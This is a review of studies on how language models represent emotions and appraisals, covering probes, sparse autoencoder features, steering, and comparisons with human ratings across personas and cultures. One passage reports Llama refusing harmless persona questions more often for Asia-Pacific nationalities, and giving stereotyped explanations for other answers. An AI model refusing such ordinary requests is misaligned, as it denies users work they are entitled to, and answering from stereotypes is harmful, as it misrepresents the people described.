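Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *From Syntax to Emotion*, doubt that probes in the middle layers detect emotions. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a layer's activations down into thousands of features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as expressions of surprise. They ran 9,870 texts about six emotions through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and sorted the most active features into three groups. Going from early to late layers, features for grammar and formatting appeared first, then features for topics and situations, and finally features for emotions. A probe that seems to find anger in a middle layer might be detecting a situation that often causes anger, such as a broken promise.

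This sequence looks a little like the route that appraisal theory describes, but concepts such as "taxi" and "errand" are not appraisals, which evaluate what happened (for example, "the driver was to blame"). Shu and colleagues had no category for appraisals and did not test for them.

They also silenced features to see which ones affected the answer, then worked backwards to the earlier features that influenced those. In Gemma 2 2B this left 105 features, of which only 28 came from the first two stages. Of those 28, 22 affected more than four of the six emotions, and most of these concerned grammar. Few early features are therefore left that could separate anger from sadness, as a feature for blame should. However, the method kept the features with the largest average effects. A grammatical feature can be active in every text, while a feature for blame would matter only in some, so averaging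 could easily hide it.

The emotion features were unevenly distributed, and none was specific to disgust. The models apparently inferred disgust from more general features, such as negative sentiment. When the researchers trained a set of multipliers to strengthen or weaken the influential features, Gemma 2 2B's F1 for disgust rose from .28 to .68. The feature they strengthened most responds to "power dynamics and social interactions", which is close to an appraisal of control. But the multipliers were applied together, so the improvement cannot be credited to that feature.

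A revised version of the study, *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, covers seven models and finds further divisions within emotions. One group of disgust features responds to contamination, such as someone eating a spoiled pistachio, and another responds to bad conduct, such as a man avoiding responsibility for his family's suffering. The second group may respond to accountability, or only to familiar kinds of bad behaviour.

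### Do appraisals come first?

Tak and colleagues also trained probes to predict the writers' own appraisal ratings. In Llama 3.2 1B, these probes improved until about layer 10 and then levelled off, just as the emotion probes had. If the model inferred the emotion from the appraisals, one would expect the appraisals to become readable first. That may still happen at an earlier token, because the probes were applied only at the colon. The model could have inferred who was to blame at "errand", for example.

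The appraisal probes may also have been detecting the emotion. Angry writers tend to rate pleasantness low and another person's accountability high, so a probe that detected only "anger" would predict both ratings fairly well. A stricter test would compare stories with the same emotion. If a probe could distinguish angry writers who blamed someone else from those who did not, it would have to be detecting more than the emotion label.

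The researchers next compared the directions of the appraisal and emotion probes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. The similarities followed the theory in every layer, but were strongest in the early layers and close to zero in the last. Tak and colleagues suggest that appraisals provide a foundation for emotions early on and that the two then separate.

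A simpler explanation for at least part of the similarity is that the probes learned from the same stories, in which anger and blame often occur together. Two probes trained on such stories will tend to point in similar directions even if the model never uses blame to infer anger. The similarities in the early layers are also the least trustworthy, because the probes could not detect the appraisals well there.

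### Raising and lowering an appraisal

Steering gives the strongest evidence that appraisals can affect the answer. For each appraisal, the researchers took the probe's direction and removed whatever it shared with the other appraisals, so that raising another person's accountability would not also lower pleasantness. They then added the remaining direction, z, to the activations:

new activations = old activations + β × z / |z|

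Dividing by the length of z makes every step the same size, and β sets that size. A negative β lowers the appraisal. The table shows which emotions became more common when the researchers changed appraisals this way at layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B. They call another person's accountability "other-agency".

| Pleasantness | Another person's accountability | What became more common |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | – | Joy and pride |
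| Lowered | – | Sadness, guilt and anger |
| – | Raised | Anger |
| – | Lowered | Guilt |
| Raised | Raised | Joy |
| Lowered | Raised | Anger |
| Raised | Lowered | Pride, while joy disappeared |
| Lowered | Lowered | Guilt and fear, while anger disappeared |

Lowering predictability also had plausible effects. It turned pride into surprise when combined with higher pleasantness, and made fear more common relative to anger when combined with lower pleasantness.

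These results agree well with appraisal theory. A pleasant event that someone else caused should also produce gratitude, but gratitude is not one of the 13 labels. The theory is less definite about the last row of the table. If an unpleasant event isn't someone else's fault, it could be the person's own fault or no one's, so sadness would be as likely as guilt.

Tak and colleagues present these shifts mainly as charts and give few figures for their size. The clearest effects are the two in which an emotion disappears. The shifts grew as β increased and were much smaller when steering was applied in the late layers. Strong steering in the early layers could have the wrong effect, such as making joy and pride less common when pleasantness was raised.

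The main weakness is that the researchers removed each direction's overlap with the other appraisals but not its overlap with the emotions. The direction for another person's accountability may contain some of the direction for anger. Adding the anger direction itself can also change the answer from about layer 9 onwards, so the experiment may have changed answers by adding the emotion rather than the appraisal. This would explain why steering an appraisal stopped working in the late layers, where the appraisal and emotion directions no longer overlap.

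Even a direction that isolated one appraisal would show only that the model can respond to that appraisal, not that it normally relies on it. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that appraisals may only be correlated with emotions inside the model, or that emotions may influence appraisals rather than the reverse.

Even if steering had failed, the probe could still have detected blame accurately, because the direction that best detects a concept may not be the one that best changes the model's behaviour. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared the two methods for truthfulness and sentiment, and found that the best directions differed in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

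Steering can also damage a model's other abilities. Tak and colleagues recommend testing for this but did not do so. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), Choi and Weber found that a model's writing remained fluent when steered towards joy but became incoherent and full of garbled profanity when steered towards anger. Shu and colleagues adjusted a small number of features and found almost no damage. Their seven models averaged .74 on four general tests both before and after the adjustment. The side effects therefore depend on the method, and those of steering appraisals are still unknown.

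### Emotion concepts in a larger model

The evidence about appraisals comes from a model with one billion parameters that named the writer's emotion correctly less than half the time. A larger model could work differently. When Sun and colleagues swapped one person's written reasoning for another's, the answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 changed more than those of Llama 3.1 8B. Outside researchers can examine Llama's internal workings but not those of the other two, so the models they can study most closely may be the ones that use appraisals least.

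Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied the company's own Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) describes their method and repeats part of it with Gemma 2 27B. Claude wrote 205,200 short stories, 1,200 for each of 171 emotions. The researchers averaged the activations for each emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all the stories, which left one direction per emotion. The directions differed mainly in how pleasant the emotion is and, to a lesser extent, in how arousing it is.

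Hollowell found the same two dimensions in Gemma, although arousal was less stable. The pleasantness dimension correlated .72 with human ratings of the emotion words. The correlation was already .48 before the first layer, where each word is still represented separately. Part of this structure therefore comes from vocabulary rather than from working out what an event means for someone.

The Anthropic researchers also tested how the directions respond to described situations. The results were clearer at the start of the assistant's reply than at the end of the user's message, perhaps because activations at the start of the reply also reflect the emotion Claude is about to express. Hollowell tested 12 situations in Gemma, measuring at the end of the message, and the most active direction was wrong every time. Some directions were highly active whatever the situation. After Hollowell corrected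 for this, the right emotion was among the top 15 of the 171 for all 12 situations. But Hollowell chose the correction after the first test failed, and treats the result as a clue rather than a finding.

Neither study tested appraisals. Both measured the pleasantness of emotions rather than of events, and this measure cannot distinguish anger from guilt. Hollowell leaves dominance, the dimension closest to control, for future work.

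### An experiment to separate the two routes

To test whether a model infers anger from blame, researchers would need to change the model's internal representation of blame without changing how it represents the rest of the story. They could start with pairs of stories that differ only in who is accountable. For example, Ruth could miss a ferry because her taxi driver stops to run an errand in one story and to let an ambulance pass in the other. Neither story should contain an emotion word, and human observers should confirm that the different reason for stopping affects both blame and anger.

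Existing materials do not isolate a single appraisal in this way. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) provides 192 pairs of emotional and neutral stories. In one pair, a man discovers either that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund or that the fund has grown by 4%. The two versions differ in goal congruence, loss and accountability at once. Keeman notes that a set based on appraisals would have to be written separately.

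The researchers would then need a direction that represents another person's accountability but not anger. They could find one by including pleasant events, such as the fisherman taking Ruth across, and removing any overlap with the emotion directions. For the main test, they would run the errand story but replace its activations along the accountability direction with those from the ambulance story. They would make this replacement at every token that carries information about who was responsible, before the emotion becomes readable.

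Suppose the model gives "anger" a probability of .70 after the errand and .20 after the ambulance. The share of this difference that passes through accountability is:

(.70 − probability of anger after the replacement) / (.70 − .20)

If the replacement lowers anger to .20, the share is 1, and the model takes the route that appraisal theory describes. If anger stays at .70, the share is 0, which suggests that the model links the event directly to the emotion word. If anger falls to .45, the share is .5, and the model uses both routes. The same replacement in the fisherman story should make gratitude less likely, whereas only removing anger would not.

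The replacement should also change the model's answer about who was responsible. If it does not, the information is stored elsewhere in the model, and a share of 0 would be uninformative. The model's rating of how unpleasant the event was should stay about the same, and replacing a random direction should have little effect.

Shu and colleagues have already tested emotion features in a similar way. In the revised study, they silenced features in one layer, which weakened the model's preference for the corresponding emotion, and then restored the features in the next layer. On average, this recovered 65% of the lost preference for disgust and 91% for fear, with the other emotions in between. The method can therefore trace how one step influences the next, but nobody has yet applied it to the step from appraisal to emotion.

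Tak and colleagues and Shu and colleagues both had their models name the emotion immediately. With chain-of-thought, a model may first write "the driver was to blame", and that sentence then becomes part of its input. Blame could therefore affect the answer through the written words even if the model never used it internally. Researchers would have to edit both the sentence and the activations to find out which the answer depended on.

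## Do models allow for the ways people differ in what they feel?

Even people with identical plans can feel differently about a cancelled ferry, for example if one blames the weather and the other blames the ferry company. Someone who knows only that the ferry was cancelled cannot tell how Ruth feels. At best, they can know the most common reaction and how much other people's reactions are likely to differ from it. Models usually identify the most common reaction, but they are much worse at estimating how much reactions vary.

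### Observers, experiencers and averages

In *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective*, Tak and Gratch asked whether GPT-4's answers are closer to what people feel or to what others think those people feel. They began with Skerry and Saxe's 200 stories. The characters are invented, so only readers can judge what they feel. GPT-4 rated each story eight times on the scales the original readers had used.

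GPT-4's average ratings for each story correlated closely with the readers' averages, at .97 for happiness, .94 for sadness and .89 for anger. The correlation for surprise was only .67, because GPT-4's surprise ratings were much higher than people's. Tak and Gratch also compared ratings of the ten appraisals that best distinguished the emotions, and found correlations ranging from .95 for pleasantness to .53 for whether the event had already happened. More of GPT-4's ratings than people's were at the ends of the scale.

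A classifier identified the intended emotion 99.7% of the time from GPT-4's ratings of all the appraisals, compared with 57% from people's ratings. GPT-4 may link each emotion to a more consistent pattern of appraisals, but its eight ratings of each story were also nearly identical, whereas the human ratings came from different people. If ratings of the same story appeared in both the training and the test data, the classifier could have recognised the story rather than the emotion.

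In their second study, Tak and Gratch used the 1,200 crowd-enVENT texts that had been rated by the writer and five readers. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The "average reader" in the table is the average of the five readers' ratings, and the last row gives the mean across all 21 appraisals.

| | Writer and average reader | Writer and GPT-4 | Average reader and GPT-4 | Readers with one another |
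|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | .81 | .80 | .91 | .74 |
| Writer's responsibility | .68 | .66 | .78 | .58 |
| Other people's responsibility | .60 | .59 | .75 | .56 |
| Writer's control | .48 | .43 | .58 | .42 |
| Urgency | .33 | .26 | .47 | .27 |
| Acceptance of the consequences | .12 | .12 | .08 | .09 |
| Mean of 21 appraisals | .50 | .46 | .63 | .43 |

GPT-4 agreed more with the average reader than with the writer on 20 of the 21 appraisals. The exception was whether the writer could accept the consequences, on which there was little agreement of any kind. GPT-4 also matched the readers' majority choice of emotion label more often than the writer's own. Tak and Gratch conclude that GPT-4 has learned the viewpoint of a general observer.

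However, they compared one writer with an average of five readers, and almost any sensible set of ratings will match an average better than it matches one person. We can roughly estimate how well GPT-4 would agree with a single reader by treating the alphas as correlations. If two readers correlate .43, the average of five has a reliability of about .79, and GPT-4's expected agreement with one reader is

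.63 × √(.43 / .79) ≈ .46

That is the same as GPT-4's agreement with the writer. An alpha is not exactly a correlation, so the true figure could be a little higher, but averaging probably explains most of the gap. GPT-4 therefore resembles the average observer, but it is not clearly closer to any one observer than to the person who had the experience.

Nobody has yet repeated this comparison with the newer models in *CAREBench*, although its stories have ratings from both experiencers and observers. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only with the experiencers. Both models matched the experiencers' appraisal ratings more closely than the typical observer did. This could be because the models' ratings resemble the average of observers' ratings, or because the models understand experiencers better.

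The distinction matters because observers' answers differ systematically from experiencers', and a model that copied observers perfectly would reproduce those differences. In *CAREBench*, experiencers who reported positive emotions chose 4.05 groups of emotion words on average, while observers chose 3.38. For negative emotions, the averages were 3.43 and 3.17. Observers also overestimated how urgent the situation had felt. They chose most emotions less often than experiencers did, but loneliness, panic, guilt and confusion were relatively more common in their answers.

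### Predicting disagreement

In *Modeling Subjectivity in Cognitive Appraisal with Language Models*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how closely the spread of a model's repeated appraisal ratings matches the spread of people's ratings. They used the crowd-enVENT texts, the Skerry and Saxe stories and 40 of the Reddit posts about COVID-19. They set each model's randomness to the level that brought its answers closest to people's.

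The next table shows the results for crowd-enVENT. Lower numbers are better in every column. Variance is the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean, so it is zero if everyone gives the same rating. The fine-tuned model is DeBERTa, a smaller language model that the researchers trained on other crowd-enVENT texts.

| | Wasserstein distance | Error in the mean | Error in the variance |
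|---|---|---|---|
| Random ratings | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| "Majority" baseline | 1.39 | 1.28 | .88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.09 | .90 | .83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.08 | .92 | .82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.01 | .93 | .82 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | .95 | .85 | .74 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | .77 | .67 | .84 |

The majority baseline presumably gives the most common rating every time, which amounts to predicting that people never disagree. The language models predicted the variance in people's ratings only slightly better than this baseline. Training DeBERTa on human ratings considerably improved its estimates of the mean rating, but it was still very slightly worse than all the larger models at predicting the variance.

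Some of this error is unavoidable, because five readers are too few to measure disagreement well. If ratings follow a bell curve, a model that predicted the true variance for every text would still miss the variance among five particular readers by an average of a little over half that true variance, or about .48 here. The models' errors of .74 to .83 are therefore closer to the best possible result than they look. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of raters and recommend at least 30 per text.

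Two of the models also received descriptions of different people, including demographic details and personality traits. This reduced the Wasserstein distance for Qwen2.5 7B from 1.08 to .96 and improved its estimates of both the mean and the variance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the distance hardly changed and the error in the mean rose from .90 to 1.01. Personality traits helped Qwen more than the demographic details did, but they made Llama worse. Using each model's reported confidence in each possible rating as the spread increased the distance for both models.

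Sun and colleagues set models the more specific task of predicting which appraisals observers would disagree about. For Ruth's missed ferry, observers might agree that the event was unpleasant but disagree about whether the driver was responsible. The researchers ranked the 22 appraisals in each story by how much the five observers' ratings varied, and again by how much the model's ratings varied. They tried this by repeating an identical question, and by giving the model a short biography of each observer, each observer's written reasoning, or both. The table shows the correlations between the two rankings for the four open models they tested.

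| | Repeated question | With biographies | With reasoning | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | .20 | .22 | .27 | .28 |
| PsyLLM | .08 | .03 | .23 | .14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .09 | −.06 | .13 | .02 |
| EmoLLaMA | −.06 | −.09 | −.12 | −.12 |

Guessing at random which appraisal was the most disputed would be right 4.5% of the time. With repeated questions, the models were right between 3.4% and 5.4% of the time, and no condition raised this above 8.6%. The small number of observers again limits how high any model could score. The test did not include GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it is unclear whether stronger models would do better.

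Biographies brought the overall spread of Qwen's ratings slightly closer to that of the observers, but moved Llama's and PsyLLM's further away. The observers' reasoning helped all four models match the spread. Inferring ratings from that reasoning is much easier, because someone who writes that the driver was to blame has practically given their rating of the driver's accountability.

Biographies may help so little because they rarely include the facts that affect how someone feels about a situation. A model cannot learn from age and personality that Ruth had turned down an earlier ferry, or that an observer has a brother who drives a taxi. On crowd-enVENT, too, readers' gender and experience made little difference.

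### How different one anger is from another

One person can also feel the same emotion about two events but appraise them quite differently. Ruth, for example, may be angry with a taxi driver on Monday and about a leaking roof on Tuesday. *Too Categorical to be Human* examines this kind of variation with CoRE, a benchmark of 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions. The researchers based the first scenarios on examples from Smith and Ellsworth's 1985 study, had GPT-4o write more, and had people check, correct or replace them.

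Seventy-two Americans and eight models rated 17 appraisals on 11-point scales, with the emotion named in the instructions. Each person rated 30 scenarios. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks or skipped too many questions, which left 41 participants and a mean of 3.7 ratings per scenario. They then averaged the ratings for each scenario. CoRE therefore measures how an emotion varies from one situation to another, but provides little information about how people vary in the same situation.

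The researchers treat each scenario as a point with 17 coordinates, one for each appraisal. The scenarios for each emotion, such as anger, form a cloud of points. The between-emotion distance is the average distance between two clouds. To get the within-emotion distance, the researchers split one cloud at random into halves, measure the distance between the halves, and average over many splits. Both measures use a version of Wasserstein distance. A high ratio of between-emotion to within-emotion distance means that scenarios for the same emotion are much more alike than scenarios for different emotions.

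An invented example with one appraisal, another person's accountability, shows how this works. There are four scenarios for each emotion:

| | Anger ratings | Sadness ratings | Between | Within | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 9, 10, 10, 11 | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| People | 5, 7, 9, 11 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 4 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

The model and the people both rate anger as involving more blame than sadness. But people's ratings also include anger with little blame and sadness with a good deal of it, so a blame rating of 6 could belong to either emotion.

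The actual results are a milder version of this example. The next table gives F1 scores for a classifier that tried to identify the emotion from the 17 ratings. A score of about .07 would be expected by chance. The last two columns show the results after the researchers added random error to the models' ratings.

| | Between | Within | Ratio | F1 | Ratio with added error | F1 with added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
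| People | 4.65 | 3.60 | 1.29 | .26 | – | – |
| QwQ 32B | 5.31 | 2.80 | 1.90 | .63 | 1.51 | .52 |
| GPT o4-mini | 5.36 | 2.57 | 2.08 | .69 | 1.61 | .57 |
| Phi-4 | 5.32 | 2.50 | 2.13 | .69 | 1.61 | .54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.39 | 2.45 | 2.20 | .71 | 1.72 | .62 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.42 | 2.38 | 2.28 | .73 | 1.73 | .62 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 5.43 | 2.26 | 2.40 | .80 | 1.72 | .66 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.38 | 2.22 | 2.43 | .74 | 1.66 | .57 |
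| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5.44 | 2.15 | 2.53 | .80 | 1.80 | .69 |

Models' ratings of different emotions are about 15% further apart than people's, but the larger difference is that their ratings of the same emotion vary much less. The newest models, such as Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, have the highest ratios of variation between emotions to variation within them, so general progress has not made models more like people in this respect.

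The classifier's mistakes show which emotions overlap. Using people's ratings, it mistook half of the disgust scenarios for contempt and 47% of the shame scenarios for guilt. Using the models' ratings, the rates were 17% and 23%. Accountability was part of the difference. In the models' ratings, two emotions that differ in who is responsible were 1.11 to 1.19 times as far apart as two that do not. In people's ratings the figure was 1.06, which could be due to chance. Since who is held responsible is one of the better-established differences between anger and guilt, the models' ratings may fit the textbook pattern more closely than this group of people's ratings do.

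The researchers also asked people and models directly which appraisals distinguish one emotion from another, such as pride from hope. The models' answers correlated moderately with the differences in their own ratings, averaging between .24 and .55, compared with only .06 for people. People may lack insight into how they appraise events, whereas a model can use the same general description of pride for both tasks.

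### Could noisy ratings explain the difference?

Careless or idiosyncratic ratings would also produce these results, because they would make scenarios for the same emotion look more different than they are and make emotions harder to tell apart. This is a serious concern. Ratings averaged across 3.7 people had a reliability of only .44, so more than half of the variation in the averages came from something other than the scenarios.

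The CoRE researchers first checked whether the disagreement was random. Each participant's departures from other people's ratings in one half of the scenarios correlated at .66 with their departures in the other half. People evidently had stable ways of appraising events, which answers the concern about carelessness but not the whole objection. If one participant always rates effort high, another always rates it low, and they rate different anger scenarios, the scenarios will appear to differ in effort even if they don't.

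A second check varied how many people's ratings were used for each scenario. The human ratio was 1.09 with one person's ratings and 1.29 with all the available ratings. A curve fitted to these results suggests that the ratio would reach 1.39 with an unlimited number of people, still well below the lowest model's 1.90. But no scenario had more than six raters, and the estimate assumes that the curve keeps its shape far beyond that.

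In the third and most convincing check, the researchers estimated how much each human average would change with a different set of raters, then added random error of that size to the models' ratings. This narrowed the difference but did not remove it. The lowest model ratio fell to 1.51 and the lowest F1 to .52, and on average 73% of the gap in F1 remained. The difference in within-emotion variation became uncertain only for QwQ 32B, where it was statistically significant in three of five trials.

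Even this test may be biased toward the conclusion, because it matches the size of the error but not its share of the total variation. If models use a wider range of the scale than people do, as GPT-4 did on the Skerry and Saxe stories, the same error affects their ratings less. Noise alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large, but the gap's true size will remain uncertain until many more people rate each scenario.

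The evidence that models resemble one another is weaker. For a given emotion, the average distance between two models was 2.37, compared with 4.14 between two random groups of people. Adding error to the models raised their distance to 3.76. The human groups had rated fewer scenarios per emotion (6.6 on average, compared with 17.4 for the models), which exaggerates the distance between those groups. Correcting for this alone raised the models' distance by about 0.4. The researchers did not combine the two corrections, which together might remove most of the gap.

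Another measure compares only how the appraisals are ranked for each emotion. On this measure, where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was .90 among models and .62 among groups of people. The gap was largest for disgust and smallest for happiness. Models from the same company did not agree noticeably more than models from different companies, so the researchers suspect that the models are similar because they were trained on much the same text.

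### Without the emotion word

Naming the emotion in the prompt might have made the models' answers more typical. When the researchers removed the word, all eight models distinguished between emotions less sharply, but still more sharply than the human participants, who had always seen the word.

Without the emotion word, the models also had to infer the emotion, and their answers fitted a different emotion from the intended one 47% of the time. To measure this, the researchers had another language model read each model's 17 descriptions of how it would feel in a scenario and choose one of the 15 emotions. It chose the intended emotion between 46% of the time, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 57%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Muse Glimmer. Chance would give about 7%.

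Every model conveyed pride, sadness, guilt, fear, disgust and frustration at least three quarters of the time. None conveyed contempt, and none conveyed anger in more than 36% of the anger scenarios. The judge most often assigned misplaced scenarios to frustration. Many of these are probably not mistakes about the event, since a person whose plans were spoiled by someone else could feel both angry and frustrated, and the judge had to choose one. No human participants did the task without the word, so 47% cannot count as a failure rate by human standards.

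The misreadings do not explain the categorical pattern, which remained when the researchers kept only the scenarios that a model had read as intended. On those scenarios, the ratios ranged from 1.51 to 1.85 for models and from 1.24 to 1.33 for people.

To find out when the pattern arises, the researchers also tested six versions of one model, Olmo 3 7B, saved at different stages of its training. After the first stage, in which the model learned to predict internet text, both the variation within emotions and the distance between them were already below the human level. The distance rose most during the next stage, midtraining, which used material rich in reasoning. Later training to follow instructions and give preferred answers changed neither measure much, but made the model more decisive about its final rating.

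This is evidence against the idea that the training that makes chatbots agreeable causes the categorical pattern. But it comes from a single small model, and the first version may not have understood the questions well. A model that gives similar ratings to everything will show little variation within emotions and little distance between them.

### Nationality, personality and culture

A user can give a model a persona by asking it to answer as a particular kind of person. If the model understands how people's backgrounds affect their appraisals, its answers should differ between personas as they do between real people with those backgrounds.

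In *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) had four models answer as people of 110 nationalities: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini. Each model was asked for the main emotion it would feel in 7,665 events from the International Survey on Emotion Antecedents and Reactions, a collection of people's own experiences. For "a big fight with my parents", Gemma answered anger when assigned American nationality and sadness when assigned Zambian nationality.

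The models chose shame more often for people from Asia and the Pacific, and fear, joy and disappointment more often for Africans. They chose embarrassment and regret more often for Western Europeans, and frustration and disgust more often for Eastern Europeans. Most of these differences were statistically significant, but with 843,150 combinations of event and nationality, even a tiny difference would be statistically significant.

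The models' explanations give better grounds for suspecting stereotypes. For a heated discussion with a spouse about a new house, Llama chose shame for a Chinese person, citing harmony and Confucian values. It chose frustration for an Indian, because of family expectations, and anxiety for an American, who worried about how the conversation might affect the relationship. Only the American's reason is an appraisal of the argument itself. Llama also refused to answer 6.0% of the time for Asia and the Pacific, compared with 3.3% to 3.8% for other regions. For example, it refused to answer as a North Korean getting into a crowded bus.

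Kamruzzaman and colleagues found that the models' answers often differed from those of people in the countries concerned, especially on negative emotions. But the survey covers only 16 countries, so at least 94 of the nationalities had no human answers for comparison. Some of the event descriptions also name the emotion.

In CoRE, by contrast, nationality made almost no difference. The researchers gave the eight models personas of five nationalities (American, Mexican, Nigerian, Danish and Japanese), and *Too Categorical to be Human* reports that the resulting appraisal ratings were statistically indistinguishable from those without a persona. The two results are compatible, because CoRE named the emotion and the other study asked the models to name it. A model might choose shame more readily for a Japanese person but describe everyone's shame in the same way. A study would have to measure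 both emotion choices and appraisals in the same models to test whether differences in appraisal explain the differences in choice.

Personality had a much larger effect. CoRE described a person as high or low on each of five traits, such as agreeableness and openness. Low levels changed the models' ratings more than high levels did, most of all for openness. Describing someone as very open changed the ratings for 4% of the combinations of emotion and appraisal, while describing someone as closed-minded changed them for 47%. The models seem to treat openness as normal. When answering as a highly neurotic person, every model rated situations as requiring more effort, which is plausible.

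The personality descriptions increased the variation within emotions, making the models look more human by that measure. But in 81% of the combinations of model and personality, they also moved the ratings further from the participants' own. The descriptions that reduced the categorical pattern most also tended to make the ratings less accurate.

*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared models with better human data on cultural differences. An earlier study had asked 598 people, half European American and half Latin American, how strongly they would express 12 emotions in four everyday situations. The researchers were most interested in the difference between engaging emotions, which connect people (such as friendliness and guilt), and disengaging emotions, which assert the individual (such as pride and anger). Latin Americans said they would express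 engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, and European Americans said the opposite.

Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o mini, each answered the same questions 190 times in the role of people from the United States, Mexico and Chile. All six expressed engaging emotions more strongly for every group. This matched Latin Americans but not European Americans, although the models were presumably trained on far more text by European Americans. The models particularly favoured pleasant engaging emotions such as friendliness and closeness, so their answers may reflect a general preference for warmth that happens to suit one of the two cultures.

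The models' answers were also heavily concentrated on a few ratings, and making them more random barely brought them closer to people's. Switching the language had more effect. The Latin American participants had answered in Spanish, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues first questioned the Mexican and Chilean personas in Spanish. When they used English instead, all six models reproduced more of the cultural differences overall. The models had evidently captured some information about these differences that was less well reflected in their Spanish answers.

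The human study measured how strongly people express emotions, not how strongly they feel them. An American and a Chilean may be equally proud of a promotion but differ in how much pride they show. A model could misjudge how much each of them shows and still be right about what each of them feels.
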